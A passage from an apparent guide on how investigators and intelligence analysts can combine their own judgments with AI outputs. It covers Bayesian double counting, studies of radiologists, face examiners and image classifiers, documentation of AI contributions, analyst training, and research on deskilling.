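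The combined figure depends heavily on the starting probability. If the analyst and the model had both started at 10%, the evidence must have been much stronger to bring them to 70% and 80%, and the combined figure would be 99%. If both had started at 90%, each would have found evidence against ownership, and the combined figure would be 51%. A language model's "80%" rarely comes with a starting figure, so an investigator who wants to multiply should give the model one or ask for the likelihood ratio.

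Multiplication also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the official owns the supplier. In either case, knowing what the contracts show should not help anyone guess what the invoices show.

### Two readings of one document

This assumption fails if the analyst and the model both relied on a single letter in which the brother-in-law calls himself "the owner". Suppose the model read the letter thoroughly and reached 80%, while the analyst skimmed it and reached 70%. The right formula is then:

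posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the model's evidence × likelihood ratio of whatever the analyst adds to it

The analyst adds nothing to the letter, so the last ratio is 1 and the answer stays at 80%. If the analyst had been the more careful reader, the answer would be nearer 70%. If the analyst had also interviewed a former employee, and the interview had a ratio of 1.5, the answer would rise to 86%. If somebody forged the letter, the analyst and the model are both wrong, even if they agree.

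In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating shared evidence as separate. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if both reacted to the same shadow on a scan, the second flag adds little information, and a doctor who neglects the overlap will be far too sure of the diagnosis.

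Overlap here means the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In an invented example, an analyst estimates how much money an official received by averaging ten equally reliable records. An AI system bases its estimate on five records, four of which the analyst has already used. Compared with ignoring the AI, counting the shared records twice makes the average squared error about 2% larger, while counting each record once makes it 9% smaller. If a stronger system uses ten records, eight of them shared, the error is 10% smaller than without the AI, even with the double counting.

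A weak AI system can make a careful analyst less accurate even when its output contains no false statements, because the analyst may double-count evidence that the AI has also used. Amin and colleagues show mathematically that when the AI's information overlaps enough with the person's, giving the AI to someone who double-counts is never the best arrangement, however good the AI becomes. They ran no experiment, but their result supports the simple precaution of giving the model records that the analyst hasn't read.

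Asking a second model helps little, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. If they shared three-quarters of their mistakes, it would be right only 83% of the time, barely better than one model alone.

### When a weaker judge still helps

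Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They asked 145 people to identify objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories and rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, all now old, did the same task after different amounts of training on distorted images. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs.

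The confidence of two people had a correlation of about 0.7, and that of two classifiers between 0.65 and 0.75. For a person and a classifier it was only about 0.4. A simplified version of their mathematics shows what follows. Let h and m stand for how well the person and the machine separate right labels from wrong ones, and ρ for the correlation between them. The strength of the pair is:

s = √[ (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²) ]

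The table applies this to a person with a strength of 1.

| Partner | Correlation | Strength of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good person | 0.7 | 1.08 |
| An equally good machine | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| A machine 80% as strong | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| A machine 80% as strong | 0.7 | 1.01 |
| A machine half as strong | 0.4 | 1.01 |

A somewhat weaker machine can be as useful as a second person of equal skill, because it makes different mistakes. It adds almost nothing if it is much weaker or makes mistakes similar to the person's. Likewise, in the experiment, a person paired with a machine often did better than two people or two machines, but only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. Adding the weakest classifier did not always help more than adding another person.

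Using the judges' confidence also improved accuracy. With the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the statistical model used only the two labels, and 74.8% of the time when it also used both confidence scores and had learned which objects each judge tended to confuse. An investigator who writes "fairly sure" beside a judgment therefore provides useful information.

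In this experiment, a computer combined all the answers after learning from images with known labels, and the people never saw the machines' answers. The correlations come from pictures of cars and bears, so an agency can't use them to judge how much its analysts' mistakes overlap with a language model's. The agency could find out by giving both the same closed cases and counting the mistakes they share.

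### Face examiners and algorithms

Some of the best-known evidence for combining people and machines comes from forensic work. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues tested 184 people on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The participants were 57 forensic face examiners, 30 specialists who make quicker checks, 13 "super-recognisers" who are unusually good at recognising faces, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. They rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The researchers also ran four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs, and the newest scored above the median face examiner.

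The researchers then averaged the ratings. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. NIST, the American standards institute that led the study, announced that trained people did best when paired with a computer. David White, one of the researchers, wrote in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that one examiner combined with the algorithm achieved perfect accuracy on this test. The test had only 20 pairs, which made a perfect score easier to achieve than on a longer test.

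*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) later found that averaging two partners' judgments helped more when the partners were closer in accuracy. It reanalyzed the 2018 data and an older test in which 73 people, including 27 examiners, judged 84 pairs. It measured accuracy with AUROC and compared the partners' averaged judgments with those of the more accurate partner alone.

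On the older test, the algorithm scored 0.947. People who scored as low as about 0.855 could still improve its results, but people who scored lower mostly made them worse. When the researchers averaged each person's answers with the algorithm's, about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the algorithm alone. On the 2018 test, the same averaging gave a mean score of 0.944, below the algorithm's own 0.958. The score was 0.975 when the researchers averaged only with people close enough to the algorithm in accuracy and otherwise used the algorithm's answer.

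The researchers chose the cut-off using the same scores they then used to measure its benefit, so it would probably work slightly less well with new people. The algorithms are also old. If current ones are much more accurate, fewer people will be close enough to them in accuracy to help. The study used prepared pairs of photographs, whereas police often look at the most similar faces from a search of millions.

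Averaging requires the examiner to judge the photographs without knowing the algorithm's score, and someone else to combine the two figures. Most investigators who use AI instead see its output and combine it with their own view in their heads.

### Radiologists who combined badly

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports the best-documented test of how well experts combine a machine output with other evidence and their own judgment. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probability for each medical condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. Some radiologists judged the same patients under all four combinations, at least two weeks apart, so the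 researchers could compare the same radiologist's judgment of the same patient with and without the AI.

No test can settle every diagnosis, so the standard of accuracy was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI, an algorithm from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI and a radiologist would have been more accurate still.

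The radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's figures, but on average they were no more accurate and took about 4% longer. The AI improved their accuracy when it was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula that allows people to give evidence the wrong weight:

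log(posterior odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the person's own evidence)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = d = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for what they already know. The radiologists' estimates fitted best with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI much too little weight compared with their own view. With those weights, the analyst's 70% and the model's 80% would combine to 75%, instead of the correct 90% if their evidence is independent.

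Under-weighting can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still improves. In the formula that fitted best, the radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own evidence, though both came from the same X-ray. This can push someone the wrong way. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates 70%, and the AI gives 40% from the same shadow. Because 40% is above the base rate, a radiologist with the weights above would treat it as evidence for the condition and move up to 77%. But if the AI's 40% reflects a weaker reading of the same shadow, the estimate should probably go down.

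The data fit this account. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI as independent would have pushed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and access to the AI increased the average error in those cases by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, treating it as independent would have pushed the radiologist in the right direction without going too far, and the average error fell by 0.095. In the rest, where the radiologist risked going too far, the average error rose by 0.032.

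The researchers inferred these habits from the radiologists' figures without observing their reasoning, and had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. But explanations that left out either mistake fitted the figures clearly worse. Given how the radiologists behaved, the researchers calculated that it would be best to send most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it, and few to a radiologist using it.

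### Later work on the radiologists

Individual results varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined 140 of them and found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

The economist Daniel Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from all 227 radiologists and also examined calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Across 15 conditions, their accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated gained more from AI, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of calibration. This fits the idea that people need to know when to doubt themselves, but the link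 was no longer statistically clear in several alternative analyses, including one that measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE).

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. It also reanalyses the radiologists' data and finds suggestive evidence that the radiologists revised their beliefs in some of the same ways as the participants in that experiment.

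Experience on the job may change how much weight radiologists give to AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Patient mortality didn't change. The falling rejection rate could mean that the radiologists had learned how reliable the tool was or that they had stopped checking it, and the rate can't show which because it measures agreement with the AI, not accuracy.

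### What carries over to investigation

Investigators probably double-count evidence too, since they often read the same files as the AI. An AI summary that agrees with an analyst's reading of an interview transcript feels like confirmation, even if both depend on the same sentence from one witness.

It is less clear that investigators give AI too little weight. The radiologists saw only probabilities from an image classifier, whereas investigators often read fluent reports that may persuade them more. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to generative AI.

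Dividing cases between a model and an analyst suits some investigative work better than other work. An agency could let a model sort invoices alone where it has proved accurate, and have an analyst judge the ambiguous ones without seeing the model's score. It shouldn't leave a decision to search someone's home to a model alone. For that decision, the investigator can list the records behind each judgment, cross out the duplicates and then decide how much evidence remains.

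### Comparing hypotheses instead of numbers

Many judgments in an investigation don't come with numbers that can sensibly be multiplied. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer, applies similar logic without numbers. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, which isn't always the one with the most evidence for it.

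In the supplier case, the explanations might be secret ownership, bribery and fair competition. Payments to the official's household are about as likely under secret ownership as under bribery, so their likelihood ratio between those two is about 1.

An AI system can help by suggesting explanations the analyst has missed or by filling in a second copy of the table. The analyst should complete the first copy independently and then compare the two cell by cell. Comparing cells is more useful than comparing conclusions because it identifies which piece of evidence the analyst and the system interpreted differently. The analyst also needs to merge rows that come from the same source. Otherwise, if the system splits one witness's statement into five rows, that witness will be counted five times.

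The method has a mixed record, even without AI. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts trained to use it with analysts from the same cohort who used no particular method. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the error by 61%. The study covered one task and a modest number of analysts, but it is a reason to use the table to find gaps and disagreements rather than to calculate the answer.

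### Giving the AI the opposing case

An investigator can also ask an AI system to argue against the favoured explanation: "Make the strongest case that this supplier won its contracts on price, and cite a document for each point." As with rival theories, the model will produce an argument whether or not the files support it, so only the documents it cites can count as evidence. It helps to ask for the strongest case for ownership in a separate session, because a weak case for one explanation means more when it can be compared with the strongest case for the other.

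In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups of people produced more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. An AI told to disagree is also playing a role, and an investigator who knows this may dismiss it easily. A colleague who has read the file and really doubts the theory is probably more useful. But the AI is available for every case, and fear of being unpopular with the team won't keep it from objecting.

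### Finding the evidence that divides the two views

Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the official owns the supplier, but the model's report gives a 90% probability that the official only takes bribes from it. Averaging gives each explanation a 50% probability, which reflects neither view and doesn't help the analyst decide what to do next. It is better to look for a record that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

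The figures below are invented, and treat ownership and bribery as equally likely and as the only possibilities.

| Record to look for | Chance of finding it if the official owns the supplier | Chance if the official only takes bribes | Probability of ownership if found | Probability of ownership if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to the official's household | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
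| A letter from the official appointing the director | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
| A share of the profits paid to the brother-in-law | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

Finding more household payments wouldn't help here, however many turned up. The letter would be the most convincing find, but a search for it would fail 79% of the time and leave the question fairly open. The profit payments are a better place to start, because finding them and not finding them would both be informative. An investigator can ask a model to propose such records, but should estimate the chance of finding each one separately under each explanation. Failing to find a record counts as evidence only if the record, had it existed, would have survived and the search would have found it.

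### Recording what the AI contributed

A reader can't tell whether two judgments are independent without knowing how each came about. Suppose an analyst moves from 70% to 80% after reading a model's output, and reports only the 80%. A supervisor then asks the same model, gets 80% again, and becomes more confident because the two agree. The supervisor has now counted the model's output twice. A short note from the analyst on how they reached 80% prevents this.

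| What to record | Example from the supplier case |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "List everyone who owns shares in this supplier", asked in a new session |
| Model and material | The model's version; the contracts and invoices, but not the bank records |
| Contribution | Found a loan from the brother-in-law's company |
| Accepted, and why | The loan, because the signed agreement confirms it |
| Rejected, and why | A claim that a cousin owns 20%, because the register gives a different date of birth |
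| Effect on the judgment | 70% before seeing the output, 80% after |

A record of rejected claims is useful because, without it, a colleague may ask a similar question, get the same wrong answer and treat it as new. It also helps if the investigator was wrong to reject a claim. For example, if the cousin turns out to have used a false date of birth, the investigator can see from the record where to resume.

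Debora Pfaff, of the National Intelligence University, proposed a broader set of rules in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, which the CIA's in-house journal published in June 2026. She makes five recommendations:

- Separate AI contributions from human ones, and describe the prompts behind them.
- Require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques, so that human thinking stays central.
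- Use several AI models together with human judgment, so that analysts don't all reach the same conclusions.
- Train analysts to understand AI's limitations and evaluate its outputs critically.
- Keep audit logs, validate outputs and review cases in which judgments derived from AI led to mistakes.

The article argues for these measures but reports no test of them. Pfaff supports the claim that AI cannot generate new knowledge partly by noting that a language model will produce that answer if asked. Such an answer is poor evidence about what models can do, but the recommendations don't depend on the claim.

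She argues more persuasively that AI influences how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion, which makes the analyst's and the model's contributions harder to separate than the first recommendation suggests. If a model proposed looking for secret ownership, labelling the sentences it drafted would miss its main influence. The record should therefore start with the first prompt of the case. Using several models is sensible, but their agreement deserves little extra weight until the agency has checked how many mistakes they share. Reviews of past errors look especially valuable because they can show whether the other measures work.

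### Time and ritual

Records and structured methods take time. An analyst who consults a model 40 times a day and takes five minutes to document each exchange would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day on records. Software can automatically save the prompts, the model's version and the list of files. The analyst could then write reasons only for the outputs that affect a conclusion, which would take 25 minutes if there were five.

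In *Judgment Under tempo*, an essay published by the CIA in 2026, US naval intelligence analyst Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable work gradually make it harder for analysts to sustain deep understanding and restraint. He adds that these pressures rarely cause an immediate error, so managers may notice the time saved long before they notice the harm.

Analysts can also follow a formal procedure without letting it affect their conclusions. An analyst who has already settled on ownership can fill in a table of hypotheses to match, ask an AI for an opposing case, and file both unread. The report would then look more rigorous than the thinking behind it. AI makes this easier because it can produce a complete table and a polished dissent in seconds. People in the image experiment with bonuses did something similar when they chose to work out an answer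 and then submitted the AI's anyway.

An agency can check whether the procedure affects its analysts' work by taking 50 completed cases and counting how often it changed an estimate, led to a new search or caused someone to drop a claim. If it almost never did, the analysts may have been right already, or they may have completed the steps without reconsidering their conclusions. Giving some of the files to a second team that hasn't seen the conclusions would help show which. For routine cases, the agency might then keep only the automatic log and one written answer to the question "What record would change this conclusion, and did anyone look for it?"

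## Can these skills be taught, and does using AI erode them?

The methods described so far are useful to an agency only if its staff can learn them and stay proficient in them. Few studies have tested whether they can do either, and only one of the training studies below involved working intelligence analysts.

A course can seem to work when it has only made people more suspicious of AI. Someone who rejects more wrong outputs after training may have learned to recognise errors, or may be rejecting more of everything. To tell which, researchers also have to count how many correct outputs the person rejects.

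### Thirty minutes of training for analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, trained 32 US government analysts to tell photographs from AI-generated images. Each analyst judged 40 images, took a 30-minute online lesson in 2024 and then judged another 40.

The lesson used 50 generated images and seven real ones. It covered five kinds of giveaway: odd anatomy, an over-polished style, objects that could not work, impossible light or shadows, and details that don't fit the place or period. The real images had ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake.

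Half the analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real images, but its own figures point to a smaller gain. The published 9 points is the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy, whereas the effect of training is the average of those changes. If set B is s points harder than set A and training adds t points, accuracy changes by t − s for analysts who start with set A and by t + s for those who start with set B. The average of the two changes is t, and the difference between them is 2s, which doesn't depend on training.

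The paper's coefficients can also be used to compare trained and untrained analysts on the same images. The coefficients are rounded, so each figure here could be off by about a point.

| Images | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |
| Real images, both sets | 64% | 67% |
| AI-generated images, both sets | 78% | 86% |

On this reading, accuracy rose by five or six points, mostly because analysts caught more fakes. Kamali and colleagues concluded instead that accuracy improved mainly on real images.

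They also ran a separate analysis that averages the two groups and so avoids the problem. It uses two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of generated images that an analyst calls generated, and F is the share of real images that the analyst calls generated. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the analyst is better at telling generated images from real ones. A lower c means the analyst is more inclined to call any image generated.

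After training, d′ rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance, and c fell by 0.12, which could be chance. The analysts therefore got better at discrimination, with little sign that they also became more suspicious. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, by contrast, training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by five.

All the analysts took the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from practice on the first 40 images. Only five of the 97 test images had appeared in the lesson, so the learning carried over to new pictures of the same kind. The experiment didn't test video, forged documents or written outputs, and nobody tested the analysts again weeks later. Newer image generators may leave different traces than the 2024 generators did.

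### What the West Point study compared

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. The public group had all attended university and were 25 or younger. The study did not train any participants, but Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) described it as evidence that training reduces automation bias.

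Participants had seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study did not use a chatbot, although Defense One's article refers to one.

On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those are percentages of all trials, including the ones where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

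The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates under-reliance. The analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 in which cadets received AI advice on easier images (236 cadets each judged five, and about four in nine came with advice). It therefore seems to include trials where the advice matched the person's first answer, and someone who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

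It is also unclear whether cadets were better at recognising bad advice or just less willing to change their minds. Overall, they changed their answers about half as often as the public did. They responded more to advice from a source described as well tested, which is a sensible habit, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Training is only one possible reason for the difference. Cadets got 77% of the practice images right, while the public got 52%, about what they would get by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. AI chatbots also became common in the three years between the surveys. The academy's compulsory AI course can't explain the difference because, according to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, it starts with the class of 2029, who arrived after the survey.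 Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more careful than the headline, telling Defense One that the results suggest such training "could be effective".

### What should a course teach?

One proposal is general AI literacy. Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues that analysts don't need to know how to build AI tools, but do need to be able to answer three sets of questions about them:

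- What kinds of question can the tool address, and are they relevant to what the decision-maker needs to know?
- What data did its developers train it on, and how similar is that to the data in this case?
- What does the output represent (a description, a prediction, a classification or a cause), and what are its limits?

An investigator who asked these questions about the tool that matches names to the company register would learn that it finds similar names but can't tell whether two of them belong to the same person. The investigator would also know to ask whether the developers had tested it on names transliterated from another alphabet.

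Ellison's essay reports no trial, and other evidence suggests that knowledge alone helps little. In the West Point study, people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. In the law school test described earlier, people who knew more about AI were no better at judging their own scores. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which a written checklist of visual clues produced no significant improvement. Literacy training may still help an agency choose suitable tools, but none of these studies measured that.

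A second approach is to show people real errors and have them practise. Kamali and colleagues describe a comparison of five ways to teach people to spot generated images. Pointing out flaws in example images worked best, ahead of practice with feedback. But in the experiment with coloured dots, most people learned how to interpret an AI's confidence from feedback alone. The best method probably depends on the error. An instructor can point out a misshapen hand or a date of birth that doesn't match, but people have to learn about overconfidence from many answers with known outcomes, because it can't be seen in a single answer.

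Others would teach teamwork, for example through cross-training, in which team members learn about one another's roles. Tremblay and colleagues consider this promising in their review, although the studies they cover vary too much for firm conclusions. An investigator might do the AI's part of a job by hand to learn what the task involves and where it tends to go wrong.

*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills needed to work with an AI agent. Two related projects compared guided practice with self-paced learning. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reported two pilot studies in which early guidance on how to use the AI's help made teamwork on a design task much more robust but did not improve the results. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang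 and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit for teamwork on a logistics task, and guided teams also tended to score higher. Better teamwork therefore does not guarantee better results, and neither project tested whether people could tell good AI advice from bad.

It is also uncertain which teamwork skills to teach. HFES's *TG of the Month*, from a professional society for human factors research, notes that researchers commonly assume AI teammates need the same skills as human ones, and that this assumption may not be appropriate. If it is wrong, some lessons from human teamwork may not suit people who work with AI. The link between perspective-taking and success with AI suggests that others would, but nobody has shown that teaching perspective-taking improves work with AI.

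Practice on real outputs from the agency's own systems seems the best starting point for investigators, because it trains the decision they have to make. Lessons in AI literacy and teamwork can support it, but an agency shouldn't treat a good score on an AI quiz as evidence that someone can spot a false lead.

### Prompts that make people plan

Courses can teach metacognition, but software can also prompt it while people work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues tested this in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). They recruited 297 people online, who each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version of the assistant that asked them to specify their goals and divide the task into parts before it wrote a draft. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second.

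People who had the planning prompts wrote better first briefs. After the prompts were removed, they also wrote better second briefs and gave the AI clearer goals and better-structured tasks. There was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. But they rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding, much as people disliked the cognitive forcing designs that helped them most, so an agency that judged such a tool by a staff survey might drop it.

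This is one of the few experiments to find that a skill carried over to another task, although the second task was similar and came in the same session. Both groups used AI throughout, so the results don't show what participants could have done without it. The researchers work at Microsoft and did not register their analysis in advance.

*Designing Against Deskilling* did test people without AI, after they had practised fractions with an assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request. Between exercises, some participants saw a message describing how much help they had been asking for and what that meant for their learning. The message cut the odds of asking for a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of a right answer in a later test without AI by 51%. For example, if people without the message got 60% of the questions right, people with it would get about 69%.

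Some participants could also earn points for using less help: ten for a right answer with only general guidance or no AI, five if they used an intermediate result, and one if they asked for the full answer. The points had no clear effect on requests for answers or on test scores. Solving fraction problems is very different from investigating fraud, but an agency could easily copy the message. An assistant might tell an investigator, "You have accepted 30 matches today and opened the register entry for two."

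### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence of erosion comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system, ENDO-AID, to help doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The doctors then used it for some patients but not others. In the three months before the centres introduced the system, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

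Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The six-point fall has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study compared periods before and after the AI arrived without randomly assigning patients to them, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

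The later group of patients contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That difference should have raised detection slightly, which makes the fall harder to attribute to changes in the patients. But the number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less serious growths. Advanced adenomas were too rare for this to be certain.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. Their paper, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of another AI system, GI Genius. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

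| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed clearly from its starting point, once adjusted for differences between patients. The results are consistent with a modest loss or gain, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. This trial wasn't randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

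The results may conflict because the Polish doctors kept switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. If people look less carefully when they are used to having help, the fall among the Polish doctors could reflect a habit of attention rather than a lost ability. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. Such a habit would still harm patients, but a reminder might fix it, whereas a lost ability would need retraining.

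*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill only in the Polish study. No comparable study has followed detectives or intelligence analysts before and after they started using AI.

### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence that AI can stop people learning something new is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. According to Engineer's Codex, half of the 52 developers had an AI assistant.

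Anthropic, where the research took place, reported that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group showed no statistically significant gain in speed. Developers without AI ran into more errors while they worked, which apparently helped them understand the library, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Those who used AI mainly to ask about concepts learned more than other AI users, but they chose to use it that way, so they may have been better learners to begin with.

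*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave guidance instead of full answers did not show this loss on the exam.

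People often call all these results "deskilling", but the studies measured different things.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polish colonoscopies | Existing skill, on patients examined without AI | Fell, for uncertain reasons |
| Norwegian colonoscopies | Existing skill, after AI was removed | No clear change |
| Doctors' eye movements | Effort while AI was on | Fell |
| Programming library | A new skill, tested after learning with or without AI | Weaker with AI |
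| School mathematics | A skill still being learned, tested without AI | Weaker with the ordinary tutor |
| Fractions | Practised skill, tested without AI | Better when people saw feedback on their AI use |
| Professional briefs | Quality of work with AI, and later recall | Better after planning prompts |

Putting in less effort while using AI doesn't always erode skill. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who practised writing cover letters with AI-written examples put in less effort but later wrote better letters unaided. They also mention a study at a large US university that found ChatGPT's arrival had no significant effect on grades, and warn that publication bias makes it too early to draw an overall conclusion.

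### What happens to junior investigators?

Senior investigators developed much of their judgment through routine work. Someone who has read thousands of invoices knows what an ordinary one looks like and notices when a supplier's invoice numbers run without a gap, which suggests the supplier has only one customer. A junior whose AI assistant has always read the invoices may never gain that knowledge, but will still have to decide whether the assistant is right.

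Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, argues that routine use of AI gives people plenty of practice at steering it but little at evaluating what it produces. The paper is about creative work and presents no new data, but the worry applies to investigation too. A junior investigator could become very good at getting polished summaries from an AI assistant without learning to notice when a witness has changed their story.

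The damage to skills could take years to appear. Most experienced people who check AI outputs today learned their trade without AI, so studies of current experts may overstate how well the next generation will do the same job.

Supporters of AI argue that it frees juniors for harder and more instructive work. An hour interviewing a supplier's former bookkeeper may well teach more than an hour typing invoice totals into a spreadsheet. Some evidence supports them. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI and no worse afterwards. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on several quality measures than those trained conventionally, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

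But the time AI saves doesn't automatically go to harder work. Kewenig and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which AI saved office workers time without detectably changing their mix of tasks. A manager who wants juniors to spend the saved hours on interviews has to schedule the interviews, and someone senior has to be there to discuss them.

Agencies also don't need to preserve every old skill. It does no harm if investigators get slower at adding up columns of figures. The routine work worth keeping is the part that teaches people to recognise a wrong output. A junior might sort the first 100 invoices in each case by hand, then compare the results with the AI assistant's and go through the disagreements with a senior colleague. In a case with 4,000 invoices, that takes a day or so and leaves the other 3,900 to the assistant.

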